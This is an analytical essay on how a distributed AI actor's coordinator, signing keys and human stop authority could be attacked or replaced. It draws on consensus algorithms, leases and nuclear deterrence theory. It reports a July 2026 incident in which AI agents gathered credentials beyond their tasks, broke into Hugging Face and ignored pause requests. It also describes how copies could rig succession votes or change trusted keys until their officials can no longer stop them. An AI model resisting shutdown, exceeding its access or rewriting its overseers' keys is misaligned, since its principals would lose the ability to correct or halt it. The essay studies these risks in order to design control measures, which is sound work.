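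Finding a large training project is easier than finding a finished model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that threats of sabotage can work only while states can see each other's projects, and that they may not always be able to. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed agreement under which owners would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 accelerators. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a model of Large 4's size, so somebody could run one without having to register the cluster. MIRI designed the proposal to prevent dangerous development, not to find every running copy. A backup of the weights is even harder to find, because it can be stored on a disconnected disk.

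The attacker may not know whose copies it is targeting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played American officials advising the president, and proper attribution emerged as one of their main needs.

Confirming the result is difficult too. An attacker might fire five missiles that together have a 59 percent chance of eliminating every copy, then hear nothing for a day. If surviving copies had a 50 percent chance of staying silent that long, the silence would raise the chance that none survived to only 74 percent. If survivors were certain to stay silent, the chance would remain 59 percent.

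In July 2026, OpenAI found a version of its research model that it had missed when it shut down the others days earlier, even though it could search its own computers. An enemy would have to judge from outside whether any versions were left.

An attacker with a more limited aim needs less proof of success. If the goal is to prevent new signed orders for one day, the attacker only has to watch that day for actions that would need such an order, and does not have to find every disk or copy. The strike succeeds even if the officials restore the key on the second day.

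## How can copies settle which of them takes over?

A distributed AI actor that loses its coordinator needs exactly one replacement. If no copy takes over, nobody hands out new work, and if two take over, they may give contradictory orders. The other copies learn of the loss only through the coordinator's silence. But a silent coordinator may be destroyed, slow, or working normally behind a cut cable, and copies at other sites can't tell which.

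Language models make slowness more common. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* notes that the time a model spends reasoning or waiting for a tool varies unpredictably, and that one slow agent can hold up a whole team. The system in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) therefore uses regular heartbeats to check that an agent's program is running, and a time limit on each answer to catch a model that is running but stuck. But a missed deadline only suggests that something is wrong, as Kleppmann (2016) points out in a critique of the locking method Redlock.

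### What Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no procedure can fully overcome this difficulty. The proof concerns a group of programs that must agree on one of two values, such as whether site B or site C takes over. It assumes that every message eventually arrives, unaltered and exactly once, that no program lies, and that at most one stops working. But a message or a calculation can take any length of time, the programs have no synchronised clocks and so can't use time limits, and nothing tells them when one has died. Under these conditions, any procedure that never lets two programs decide differently may run forever without a decision.

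Fischer and colleagues prove that an unlucky order of messages can always keep the group undecided. If the result depended on one program's next step, that program's death before that step would leave the others stuck, so they must be able to decide without it. But they can't tell whether it is dead or slow, and its delayed step might still arrive and lead to the opposite result.

Copies can still agree in practice, because real machines have clocks and unlucky timing rarely lasts. A companion result to the theorem shows that, even without clocks, a group can always agree if a majority is alive at the start and no copy dies during the procedure. This suggests that a strike is harder to survive if it continues through the election than if it ends beforehand.

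### Electing a leader by majority

Practical systems use time limits anyway, but are designed so that a wrong guess only causes a delay. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduces Raft, a widely used method designed for groups of servers. In the five-site actor, each site could run an ordinary program that follows Raft's rules and keeps a log, a numbered record of the coordinator's decisions. The site whose program is the leader would also run the coordinator.

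Raft divides time into numbered terms. Suppose A leads in term 7 and regularly sends the other sites a heartbeat. Each of them has a timer that runs for a random length, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. A missile destroys A, and C's timer runs out first. C raises the term to 8, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each site has one vote per term, which it gives to the first acceptable candidate that asks. With votes from B and D, C has three of the five and becomes leader. It immediately sends heartbeats, so the other sites don't stand against it.

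C and another site can't both win term 8, because any two groups of three sites out of five share at least one site, and each site has only one vote in each term. If several sites stand for election at once and none gets three votes, their timers run again and one of them starts term 9. If A was only cut off and later returns, its messages still carry the number 7. The other sites reject them and reply with the higher number, so A's program gives up the lead.

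Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a group of five servers to measure how long the group took to replace it. When all the timers had the same length, votes kept splitting and an election took more than 10 seconds. Varying the timers by 5 milliseconds reduced the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With timers of 12 to 24 milliseconds, the average was 35 milliseconds, but Ongaro and Ousterhout advise against timers that short because a healthy leader can then lose its position when a heartbeat arrives slightly late. Their messages took about 15 milliseconds per round trip, so distant sites would need longer timers. Even then, the election would probably be a small part of *R*.

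### Three sites against two

An attacker now cuts cables, separating sites A and B from C, D and E. C, D and E stop receiving heartbeats from A, the current leader, and elect one of themselves to coordinate their 300 copies. A may not detect the election, but it can do little harm. In Raft, a decision takes effect only after a majority of sites have stored it, and A can reach only one other site. The 200 copies at A and B can finish the work they have but receive no valid new assignments. When engineers repair the cables, A steps down and replaces its unconfirmed entries with the new leader's.

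If bombs destroy A, B and C instead, D and E still have 200 copies, the weights and the log. But they can't elect a leader, because they have only two votes and need three of the original five. Counting only the sites that still answer would let them continue, but when the cables were cut, it would also have let A and B keep their leader while C, D and E elected another. D and E can't tell whether the other sites have been destroyed or only cut off, so the majority rule makes them wait in both cases.

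A group needs 2*f* + 1 voters to survive the loss of *f* of them, so seven sites can lose three. Adding a sixth site to five doesn't help, because a majority of six is four and the group can still lose only two. Small computers in offices can also vote. If the government adds four of them to its five data centres, it has nine voters, and an attacker must silence five to prevent an election. If a majority of voters must store each decision, the offices also need to keep the log.

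An attacker who destroyed the three sites weeks apart would have less success. After each loss, the survivors can vote to remove the destroyed site from the list of voters. Raft requires majorities of both the old and new lists to approve this change, so a cut-off minority can't use it to take control. Once A and B are off the list, only C, D and E remain, so D and E can still elect a leader after C is destroyed.

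### When the old leader keeps working

A correct election doesn't guarantee a clean handover. In October 2018, GitHub, a company that hosts software code, lost the connection between its main East Coast data centre and its network hub for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), a program that used Raft then chose new lead databases on the West Coast, as it was configured to. But the old lead databases had accepted a few seconds of changes without copying them west, including 954 in one of the busiest groups. When the connection returned, each coast held changes that the other lacked. By the time database engineers were working on the problem, the West Coast had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes. GitHub chose to protect its users' data over restoring service quickly, and service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

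A similar mistake could be worse for an AI actor. Engineers can compare two sets of database entries and merge them, but they can't undo an attack that both coordinators ordered against the same server.

One way to keep two coordinators from giving orders at once is a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for shared computer files and found that about 10 seconds worked well. A coordinator could hold a 60-second lease that a majority of sites must keep renewing. If it loses contact with them, it stops giving orders when the lease runs out, even if nobody can reach it. The new coordinator waits until then, plus a small allowance for differences between clocks, before giving its first order.

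A shorter lease means a shorter wait but more renewals, and renewing many leases at once can fail. During an outage in October 2025, a system that manages Amazon's physical servers couldn't renew its leases on them for more than two and a half hours. By then, so many had lapsed that new leases timed out before the system could finish granting them, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Engineers needed another three hours to restore them all. If 500 copies lost their authority in one short blackout, restoring it could also take longer than the blackout.

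A copy may also keep giving orders after its lease has expired. Kleppmann describes a program that checks its lease, freezes for a few minutes, and then carries on as if no time had passed. Checking more often doesn't solve this, because the freeze may come between the last check and the order. His remedy is a fencing number that rises with each new lease. If a storage system has already accepted a change numbered 34, it rejects one numbered 33. Raft's terms can serve the same purpose, since a copy that has received an order from term 8 can refuse all orders from term 7.

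The recipient has to check the number when the order arrives. The Amazon outage began when a delayed program overwrote a new plan of network addresses with an old one. The program had checked that its plan was the newest, but only before it started. Another program then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. People had to repair it by hand.

Fencing has two gaps for an AI actor. A copy at A that has heard only from the old coordinator has no reason to refuse its orders, so the actor still needs the lease. And an opponent's server won't check term numbers when a copy attacks it. The actor could close this second gap by sending all attacks through its own gateway, which would check the term numbers.

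### Voters that lie

Raft assumes that sites may crash or stop responding but always follow the protocol. An intruder who controls site C could have it vote twice in term 8, once for A and once for D. A would win with votes from A, B and C, and D would win with votes from C, D and E. The actor would then have two leaders with the same term number, and fencing couldn't distinguish between them.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease modeled this problem as a group of generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors. They proved that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. Computer scientists have since used "Byzantine" to describe members that may do anything.

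The number follows from counting overlaps. Suppose *f* of *n* sites may be dishonest. They may refuse to answer, so the others can't insist on more than *n* − *f* votes. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* sites. If all *f* dishonest sites are among those, the overlap needs at least one more, an honest site that refuses to vote twice. So *n* − 2*f* must be larger than *f*, which means

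*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

If sites only crash, one shared site of any kind is enough, which gives the earlier 2*f* + 1.

| Voting sites | Silent sites they can survive | Dishonest sites they can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, provided that messages arrive within a known time. In a war, messages may take longer than that. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for networks without a guaranteed delivery time, but it still needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

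The five sites can tolerate one dishonest member if a leader needs four votes instead of three. But then an attacker can prevent an election by destroying only two sites. The same trade-off applies to the shares of the signing key.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) avoids the need for extra agents by treating a language model's wrong answers like crashes, so 2*f* + 1 agents and a majority vote are enough. This seems reasonable for accidental mistakes that agents make independently, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who makes several agents give the same wrong answer.

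### An ordered list

The five-site actor could choose a new leader without a vote by following a fixed list, as the United States does when it replaces a president. The vice president comes first, then the Speaker of the House, and so on through the cabinet. In the actor's case, B could take over from A, then C, D and E. If the other four sites were gone, E could take over alone, whereas Raft's majority rule would have left the actor without a leader after the third loss.

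But each heir has to know that everyone higher on the list is gone. When the cables connecting A and B to the other three sites were cut, C, following a list, would have got no answer from A or B and taken over while A was still leading. Feaver and Geers's problem of multiple presidents arises in the same way. An attacker who obtains the list also knows which site to hit next, whereas under Raft the next leader depends partly on random timers.

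Ongaro and Ousterhout first planned to rank their servers so that a lower-ranked candidate would give way to a higher-ranked one. The lower-ranked server then had to wait and stand again if the higher-ranked one had failed too, but if it stood too soon, it could set back an election that was about to succeed. Each correction produced new problems, so they replaced the ranks with random timers.

A list could still be useful when too few voters survive. If bombs destroy A, B and C, D and E can't establish that themselves. An official who can confirm it could sign an order that appoints D, the next on the list, and reduces the voters to D and E.

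### Why copies make poor voters

So far the voters have been simple programs, one at each site. The 500 copies could vote instead, since they can read reports and judge which candidate would do best. But language models seem surprisingly bad at agreeing. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer one number to another. Only 41.6 percent of the 600 runs without dishonest agents ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate fell from 46.6 percent for groups of 4 to 33.3 percent for groups of 16.

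Warning agents that others might be dishonest made agreement less likely. Groups using the larger of the two models agreed in 75.4 percent of runs when their instructions didn't mention dishonest agents, but in 59.1 percent when the instructions said that some might be present, although none were. When the researchers did add dishonest agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad value. If this carries over to a succession, an attacker might delay it just by spreading a rumour that some copies are compromised.

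In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that groups of agents running a small Llama model often failed to agree even when far fewer than a third were dishonest. When an ordinary program removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. In one set of ten runs per condition, two dishonest agents among seventeen prevented agreement every time without this filter and never with it. The dishonest agents pushed for extreme numbers, which the filter is suited to removing, so a subtler attacker might get past it.

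These models are all small, and leading ones would presumably do better. But choosing which working site takes over requires little judgement, so there is not much reason to use a model. A program that counts votes is faster and easier to check.

### More copies, more votes

Even a perfectly run vote among the copies would mean little unless somebody controlled who could join. University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems* lists impersonating other members and joining without permission among the things a Byzantine member may do. Both are unusually easy for AI copies. Copies with the same weights write alike and know much the same things, so a message in the right style doesn't prove who sent it. Accidental impersonation occurred even among the July 2026 agents, which weren't trying to deceive each other. Each voter therefore needs something that a new copy doesn't automatically get, such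 as its own signing key.

Starting more copies is the simplest way to rig the vote. If each copy has one vote, an intruder who controls the 100 copies at site A can start another 301 there and hold 401 of the 801 votes, a majority. The new copies only need to run long enough to vote. If each site has one vote instead, site A has one of the five votes no matter how many copies it runs.

Adding voters can cause trouble even without an intruder. In October 2020, engineers at GitHub added new machines too quickly to a group that coordinates other services, and the group elected a second leader. According to GitHub (2020), this in effect created a second group, and the incident lasted two hours and 32 minutes. Raft lets new servers join without votes until they have caught up with the log. Changing the list of voters then requires separate majorities of the old and new lists. Under that rule,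 the intruder at A, who has only 100 of the original 500 copies, would need 251 of them to admit the 301 newcomers.

Votes can be assigned to sites, pieces of hardware or people. A site's vote is hard to multiply because a new data centre takes money and time, but one corrupt administrator may control it. A key locked inside a registered chip ties a vote to one machine, but someone else could take control of that machine. People can recognise one another and bear responsibility for their decision, but they are slow and easy to kill. Jo and Park describe a system that gives agents more voting weight as their reputation grows. Newly started copies would count for little, but an intruder could take over an agent with a good record or patiently build up a good record.

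The 3*f* + 1 rule also assumes that members fail independently. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of Castro and Liskov's protocol of the same name, points out that a software error becomes a problem once more than a third of the members share it. Even when different teams write separate versions of the program, developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. A flaw in the weights may affect all 500 copies, so they may all make the same mistake even if they vote honestly. Seven voting sites could tolerate the complete failure of any one model only if no model ran at more than two sites, which would require at least four different models. This is another reason to leave the vote to programs that don't use the model, though these can share a bug too.

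### A successor has to know what was decided

An election can choose a leader that is missing earlier decisions. Raft prevents this by having each site refuse to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Each valid decision is stored at three or more of the five sites, and a candidate needs three votes to win, so at least one of the winner's voters has that decision. That voter would have refused a candidate that lacked it, so the winner's log contains every valid decision.

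For the five-site actor, this would be a clear improvement on saving a checkpoint every five minutes. The checkpoint's age, *a*, would add almost nothing to *R*, though each decision would have to wait for a round of messages before taking effect. The log records decisions but not the reasons for them. One of the July 2026 agents wrote handover notes, but a coordinator destroyed by a missile can't. A coordinator should therefore record, as it works, why it chose a plan and what it still doubts.

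The same rule helps less after a takeover. If an intruder controlled the old coordinator for two hours, the most complete log also contains the most false entries, and Raft will not elect a site whose log is older but has fewer false entries. The officials would have to choose the point from which the new coordinator should start.

### Caretaker or full successor

If a legitimate operator wants succession, it has to decide how much power the replacement gets. It can choose a caretaker, which keeps existing work going until somebody with full authority arrives, or a full successor, which can do whatever its predecessor could. The table shows one way to divide the powers if the two officials directing the 500 copies die or lose contact.

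| Power | Caretaker | Full successor |
|---|---|---|
| Assign work within existing aims | Yes | Yes |
| Defend the government's networks | Yes | Yes |
| Pause all copies | For one hour at a time | Without limit |
| Start a new attack | No | Yes |
| Change the aims, voters or trusted keys | No | Yes |
| Extend its own term | No | Yes |

The coordinator elected by a majority of sites is a natural caretaker. The operator can limit eligibility to sites with approved software, a complete log and no sign of intrusion. Only people the government has named should be able to become full successors, since a vote among sites can establish which of them are working but not what the government wants.

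The proof required that a leader is lost should depend on what powers the replacement gets. A minute without heartbeats may be enough to replace a coordinator, because a mistake does little harm. For the officials, silence is much weaker evidence, since an attacker can cause it by cutting cables. Under the American constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a living president unable to serve, and the vice president then becomes acting president. The president can reclaim the office by denying the claim, and if the vice president and cabinet still disagree, Congress decides. The government could similarly let a caretaker begin after six hours without contact by two separate routes, but require signed statements from three named ministers before anyone becomes a full successor.

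A caretaker's authority should also expire, for instance after 72 hours, which is a day longer than the new officials need. A caretaker that could renew its own term would effectively be a full successor after a few renewals, so a person should have to sign any extension. When the term runs out, the operator might let the copies keep defending networks but make them stop everything else.

An attacker can exploit either arrangement. If the actor falls back on a caretaker, an attacker who cuts the officials' lines partially decapitates it, preventing the actor from starting new attacks until the lines are restored. If the sites immediately elect a full successor instead, an attacker who fakes the officials' deaths and controls the winning site can start attacks and replace the trusted keys. The caretaker therefore suits an operator who fears misuse more than a two-day pause in its attacks.

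The power to defend a network has to pass to another copy before any person can confirm the loss, while a new attack can usually wait for confirmation. A six-hour ceasefire offer is harder to handle because it would expire before the new officials took over. If the officials had set the conditions in advance, a caretaker could accept the offer by pausing the copies one hour at a time, and leave the final answer to the officials or their successors.

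The officials may also turn out to be alive. A caretaker's authority can then end when either official sends a signed message, just as it ended on contact under Eisenhower's rule. After a full succession, the returning officials and their replacements may both hold valid keys, so the operator should decide beforehand whose orders count. For instance, each set of officials could have a term number, and the copies would obey only the set with the highest number.

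## Does protection against decapitation make conflict less likely or harder to stop?

An actor that can quickly replace its coordinator, its key and its officials gives an opponent less reason to attack them. But the same arrangements may keep the actor fighting after its government wants it to stop. Cold War strategists debated both effects for nuclear forces, and most of what follows about AI is inferred from their arguments.

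### How fear can cause an attack

The economist Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still attack each other out of fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

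Schelling then put numbers on the choice. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks while the other waits gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it has no good reason to, perhaps by mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, and waiting is better as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*.

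With *h* at 0.5, both sides wait if each has a 20 percent chance of attacking without good reason. If one side's chance rises to 80 percent, the other does better by attacking first. The side with the 80 percent chance knows this, so it attacks too.

A surprise attack may also fail. If it succeeds with probability *Q* for either side, its value falls to *Qh* and the condition becomes

*P* < 1 − *Qh*.

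Protection against decapitation lowers *Q*. Suppose two governments each own an actor like the five-site one, winning is worth 0.9, and either side can win by blocking the other's signing key. Five missiles, one aimed at each site and each with a 90 percent chance of destroying it, would block signing 99 percent of the time. Each government would then do better to strike first if it put the chance of an unprovoked attack by the other above about 11 percent. If stronger buildings cut each missile's chance to 50 percent, the strike would work half the time, and that cutoff would rise to 55 percent.

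Schelling concluded that a side can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By this logic, each government should want its rival's AI, as well as its own, to be hard to decapitate.

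In this model fear either makes both sides attack or changes nothing. Schelling got a gradual spiral only by assuming nervous players, whose chance of shooting rises with the other player's. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2 percent plus a fraction of what it believes the other's chance to be. If the fraction is a half, both end up at 4 percent, and if it is nine tenths, both end up at 20 percent. Software that raises its alert level whenever the opponent's software does may behave more like the nervous players than the calculating ones. Owners who expect their actor to survive a strike can risk making it react less.

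### Steinbruner's argument about command

Steinbruner argued in 1981 that the greatest danger was vulnerable command, which he called "the most significant problem of modern strategic forces" (quoted in Edelman 2026, *The Three-Body Problem*). He also thought decapitation was probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively. If so, it would mainly tempt a leader who believed war was coming anyway and who might prefer a poor chance of winning to waiting to be hit. Protecting the missiles would not remove that temptation as long as their command stayed vulnerable. Similarly, a government that protected its 500 copies but kept their only signing key in one office would still invite a strike on the office.

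American command was weak at the time. In February 1977 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, tested the plan for evacuating the president. According to Edelman, the helicopter came late and nobody could find most of the officials who were supposed to leave. In the 1980s the government planned to send several teams to secret locations, each team including a cabinet secretary who could succeed the president. Edelman thinks Chinese and Russian weapons have revived the danger, though he notes that the nuclear analyst James Acton considers it manageable.

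Vulnerable command also creates pressure to act quickly. Carter described the fear that a policy of launching missiles while under attack could lead to disaster if sensors reported an attack by mistake. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wanted to remove the need for such haste. In *Strategic command and control*, he recommended first making sure that the American system would not collapse under a Soviet strike, and eventually delaying retaliation by at least 24 hours. A government can wait that long only if it expects to still be able to respond. Hermann reported that experts generally agreed stability would improve if both superpowers were confident that their command systems could survive an attack.

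A day's delay could be just as valuable for the five-site actor, because the officials could find out whether site A stopped responding because of a missile or a broken cable, and who was responsible. If they expected to lose control within minutes, they would have to let the copies retaliate on a guess.

Protection deters only opponents who know about it. Edelman recommends publicising exercises in which American leaders practise continuing to govern after an attack. The owner of an AI actor could similarly announce that the actor kept working when two of its sites were shut down in a test. Publishing the details of the succession would be riskier, because an attacker would learn what to hit.

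### When protection increases the danger

Some protective measures look like preparations for an attack. Press warns that a state that disperses its forces or switches on its wartime communications during a crisis may provoke the strike it fears. An opponent that saw the government copy its model to ten new data centres overnight might also conclude that it was preparing to attack. The government would do better to set up spare sites in peacetime. Press also points out that limited damage to a command system can look like the start of a much larger strike. A victim with a robust system has less reason to assume that a larger strike is coming.

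Other measures protect a force by giving more people the ability to use it. Arceneaux argues that handing this ability to lower-level commanders early in a crisis risks nuclear use that a state's leaders never intended. Raising readiness can look hostile. Military officers gain influence over decisions just as politicians lose oversight, which makes it harder to calm the crisis. The handover also comes when both sides are most uncertain and most likely to misread events.

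Arceneaux gives Russia as one example. In peacetime, Russia stores its warheads apart from its ballistic missiles, and a launch requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff to act together. He expects Russia to move the warheads to bases with missiles and remove the technical locks early in a crisis. He therefore thinks that approaching Russia's red lines, even without crossing them, makes nuclear use more likely.

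His argument counts against only some kinds of protection. A deep bunker or a spare radio link helps the existing leaders keep control, while early delegation gives control to others. Similarly, a second coordinator with the same limited powers makes an AI actor harder to decapitate without giving any copy more freedom to attack. Letting each site choose its own targets once contact fails also protects the actor, but five sites could then each start or widen a war.

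Better protection could also weaken a different kind of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threats of sabotage to restrain states that race to build superintelligence. A state that could make its project impossible to disable would have less to fear from those threats, so its rivals might attack before the protection was in place.

### Killing the person who could end the war

Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's national security council, in mid-March 2026, while he was in indirect talks with Washington. Usher notes that American intelligence supported the Israeli campaign that killed Washington's own negotiating partner. By then, according to Usher, the Israeli military could kill any senior Iranian official without further approval from civilian leaders, so no civilian had to weigh Larijani's value as a target against his value in the talks. Usher says the killing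 broke one of the oldest customary rules of war, that a state must not kill the official with whom it is negotiating.

Nobody can know whether Larijani would have reached an agreement, and Iran could appoint someone else. But a new negotiator would need enough authority in Tehran to make promises and enough credibility in Washington to be believed. He would also have good reason to fear for his life. By the replacement test, Larijani may have been a head for ending the war even though Iran could fight on without him. *R* would then include the time needed to rebuild trust, and the delay would hurt both sides.

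An AI negotiator would be easier to replace, since another copy could read the record of the talks and continue. But it could promise only what its principals had authorised. If the two officials died before approving a ceasefire, the new copy would have no authority to accept one, even with a perfect record of the talks.

### A threat that nobody can call off

A threat can be more convincing when it is hard to stop. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. The owner tells the enemy that the box will run until the enemy meets his demands, and that he cannot stop it himself. If the risk is 1 percent a day, the chance of war within 30 days is about 26 percent. The enemy has no reason to test the owner's nerve, because the owner can no longer back down.

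A threat works only if the enemy can end the danger by complying. An AI actor that carried on whatever the enemy did would give the enemy no reason to comply. A government using such an actor as a threat would therefore need a stop condition that the actor's copies could verify, or somebody able to call them off. Even with a stop condition, the copies might fail to recognize that the enemy had complied, and carry on.

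### Succession against the principals

Protection against an enemy can also protect the copies from their own government. Suppose officials decide that the coordinator at site A has adopted a dangerous plan, and they shut the coordinator down. The monitoring software at site B detects the silence but cannot distinguish a shutdown by officials from an enemy missile strike, so within 30 seconds it starts a replacement and loads the same plan from the log.

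A signed order to retire the plan would solve this, provided the copies still accept the officials' signatures. The copies may stop accepting them if they can choose a full successor among themselves and that successor can change the trusted keys. The next successor would inherit the new list of keys, and after a few changes of coordinator the officials might be unable to issue any order the copies recognised, even if every election followed the rules.

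The July agents suggest how the aims might change too. OpenAI judged that they adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group. OpenAI could still shut them down because it controlled the computers. If a group with changing aims also controlled its own succession and its data centres, its principals might have no way to correct it except by cutting the power.

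### Separating command from stop authority

A government could let copies of an AI agent pass the role of coordinator among themselves but reserve the authority to stop them for humans. The copies would replace a lost coordinator in seconds, and no coordinator could change the list of people entitled to stop them. That human authority would need to be harder to destroy than the copies' ability to coordinate. Otherwise an attacker might kill everyone who could stop the copies, and the fighting would continue.

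Suppose the five-site actor's government gives nine people in different cities one share each of a separate stop key, and any three can sign a stop order. An attacker would have to kill or isolate seven of the nine to prevent one. The order must also reach the copies and take effect. It would be more reliable to have servers cut off a stopped copy's network access than to count on the copy to obey, especially since some agents ignored requests to pause in July.

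The government must also decide what happens if too few of the nine are left to sign. If the copies stop, an opponent can halt the whole actor by killing seven people, but if they carry on, the same killings create an actor that nobody can call off. The government could make the copies stop attacking but continue to defend its networks. This would limit the harm in both cases, though an opponent could still end the attacks against it by killing the seven.

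### Capturing the stop authority

Anyone who captures the authority to stop the actor has decapitated it. A thief with three of the nine shares could halt all 500 copies without damaging any computers. As with the signing key, unless the government adds more holders, making stop orders harder to block also makes them easier to forge.

However, it can limit what someone can do with a few stolen shares. The table shows one possible arrangement, in which each order has its own key and each of the nine people holds a share of every key.

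| Order | Signatures needed | Holders an attacker must remove to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause attacks for six hours | 2 | 8 |
| Lift the pause early | 5 | 5 |
| Stop all copies | 5 | 5 |

A thief with two people's shares could pause the attacks for six hours but could not pause the defence. If each person could sign only one pause a week, the thief would have to steal two more people's shares to get another six hours. The other seven people could lift the pause as soon as five of them had checked what was happening. If that took an hour, the actor would lose an hour of attacks, which would count as a decapitation only if the actor could not wait that long.

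Without stealing anything, an attacker could persuade honest people to stop the copies by forging evidence that they were attacking a hospital. Responding more readily to warning signs would help the nine prevent a real disaster, but it would also make them easier to fool.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule, announced on 18 August, that favours stopping when in doubt. In June, the company's on-call staff had advised that a suspicious run need not stop. Under the new rule, automated monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after they find something concerning. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects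 them to pause the activity.

The monitoring covers all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company believes it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

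OpenAI has said that staff who receive these pages may end the experiments themselves. It is building tools to halt all work of a particular type or by a particular kind of agent, and a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The company also promised to clarify who may pause or end work and who may approve restarting it. After the incident it handled restarts separately, reviewing paused work case by case, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

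These rules suit a laboratory, where an unnecessary pause wastes time and money. Even there, an hour may be too long, since one of the July agents gave another agent six minutes to act. Automatic shutdown would be faster and work even if every member of the response team were unreachable, but it would also give control of the shutdown to any intruder who controlled the monitor.

The same rule would be a serious weakness in a war. Suppose an opponent could trigger alerts that took more than 30 minutes to disprove, and each pause lasted two hours. If it triggered a new alert each time the copies restarted, they would run for only 30 minutes in every two and a half hours, a fifth of the time. The government could require stronger evidence before pausing its defences than before pausing an attack, because mistakenly halting an attack usually does less harm.

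OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help against messages like the "GO" that led one July agent to continue. The models would still have to obey genuine stop orders, which may look just as suspicious to a copy that has been out of contact for hours.

### Could rivals agree to spare the head?

Rivals could also try to agree not to attack each other's command systems. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack is compatible with a serious military policy and can improve a country's own position. An agreement to spare command systems would serve a similar purpose by giving each side less reason to strike first for fear of losing control of its forces.

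The record of restraint in targeting enemy leaders is discouraging. Usher describes an unwritten norm against killing heads of state in war, which rested on each side expecting the other to observe it. He thinks the killing of Khamenei broke it, and warns that a leader who believes he is on a target list may act first. In the United States, according to Edelman, a 1980 presidential directive called for the ability to aim most of an initial nuclear response at military and control targets. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Spurgeon Keeny, the deputy head of the arms control agency, had doubted the need to target Soviet leaders and weapons. They thought threatening a smaller number of urban and industrial centres would be enough, so in that debate sparing the leadership meant relying on threats to cities.

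States also attack command systems because such attacks work. Press observes that almost every major American military operation since 1991 began with strikes intended to blind the enemy and disrupt its command. Many nuclear states use some of the same systems to direct nuclear and conventional forces, and an attacker may mistake a building's purpose. A government might therefore hit nuclear command during a conventional war even if it wanted to spare it.

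For an AI actor, the rivals would first have to agree on what to spare.

| Part | Could a rival identify it? | What sparing it would also protect |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Yes, if the government names them | The offices where they work |
| Coordinator | Only until it moves | Every site that could run it |
| Signing key | Only if the owner reveals where the shares are | The buildings that hold them |
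| Shared plan | Only with access to the system | The sites that store it |
| Weights | Not reliably, because backups are easy to hide | Every data centre that runs the model |

A promise to spare everything that might be a head would protect nearly the whole five-site actor, including the copies attacking the opponent. Few governments would accept that in a war. A promise to spare only the principals would be much easier to define, but would leave an attacker free to disable the actor through its key or coordinator.

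The rivals might find it easier to protect only the authority to order a stop, by sparing the people who hold it and one communication line from them to the copies. Each side would benefit from the other's ability to stop. But the list of protected people would also be a list of targets if the agreement failed, and a government might try to send attack orders over the protected line. Limiting the line to a few short messages a day would not prevent this, since an attack order can be as short as a stop order. The opponent would have to inspect the receiving software to confirm that it accepts only stop orders, and the inspection could show the opponent how to forge or block those orders.
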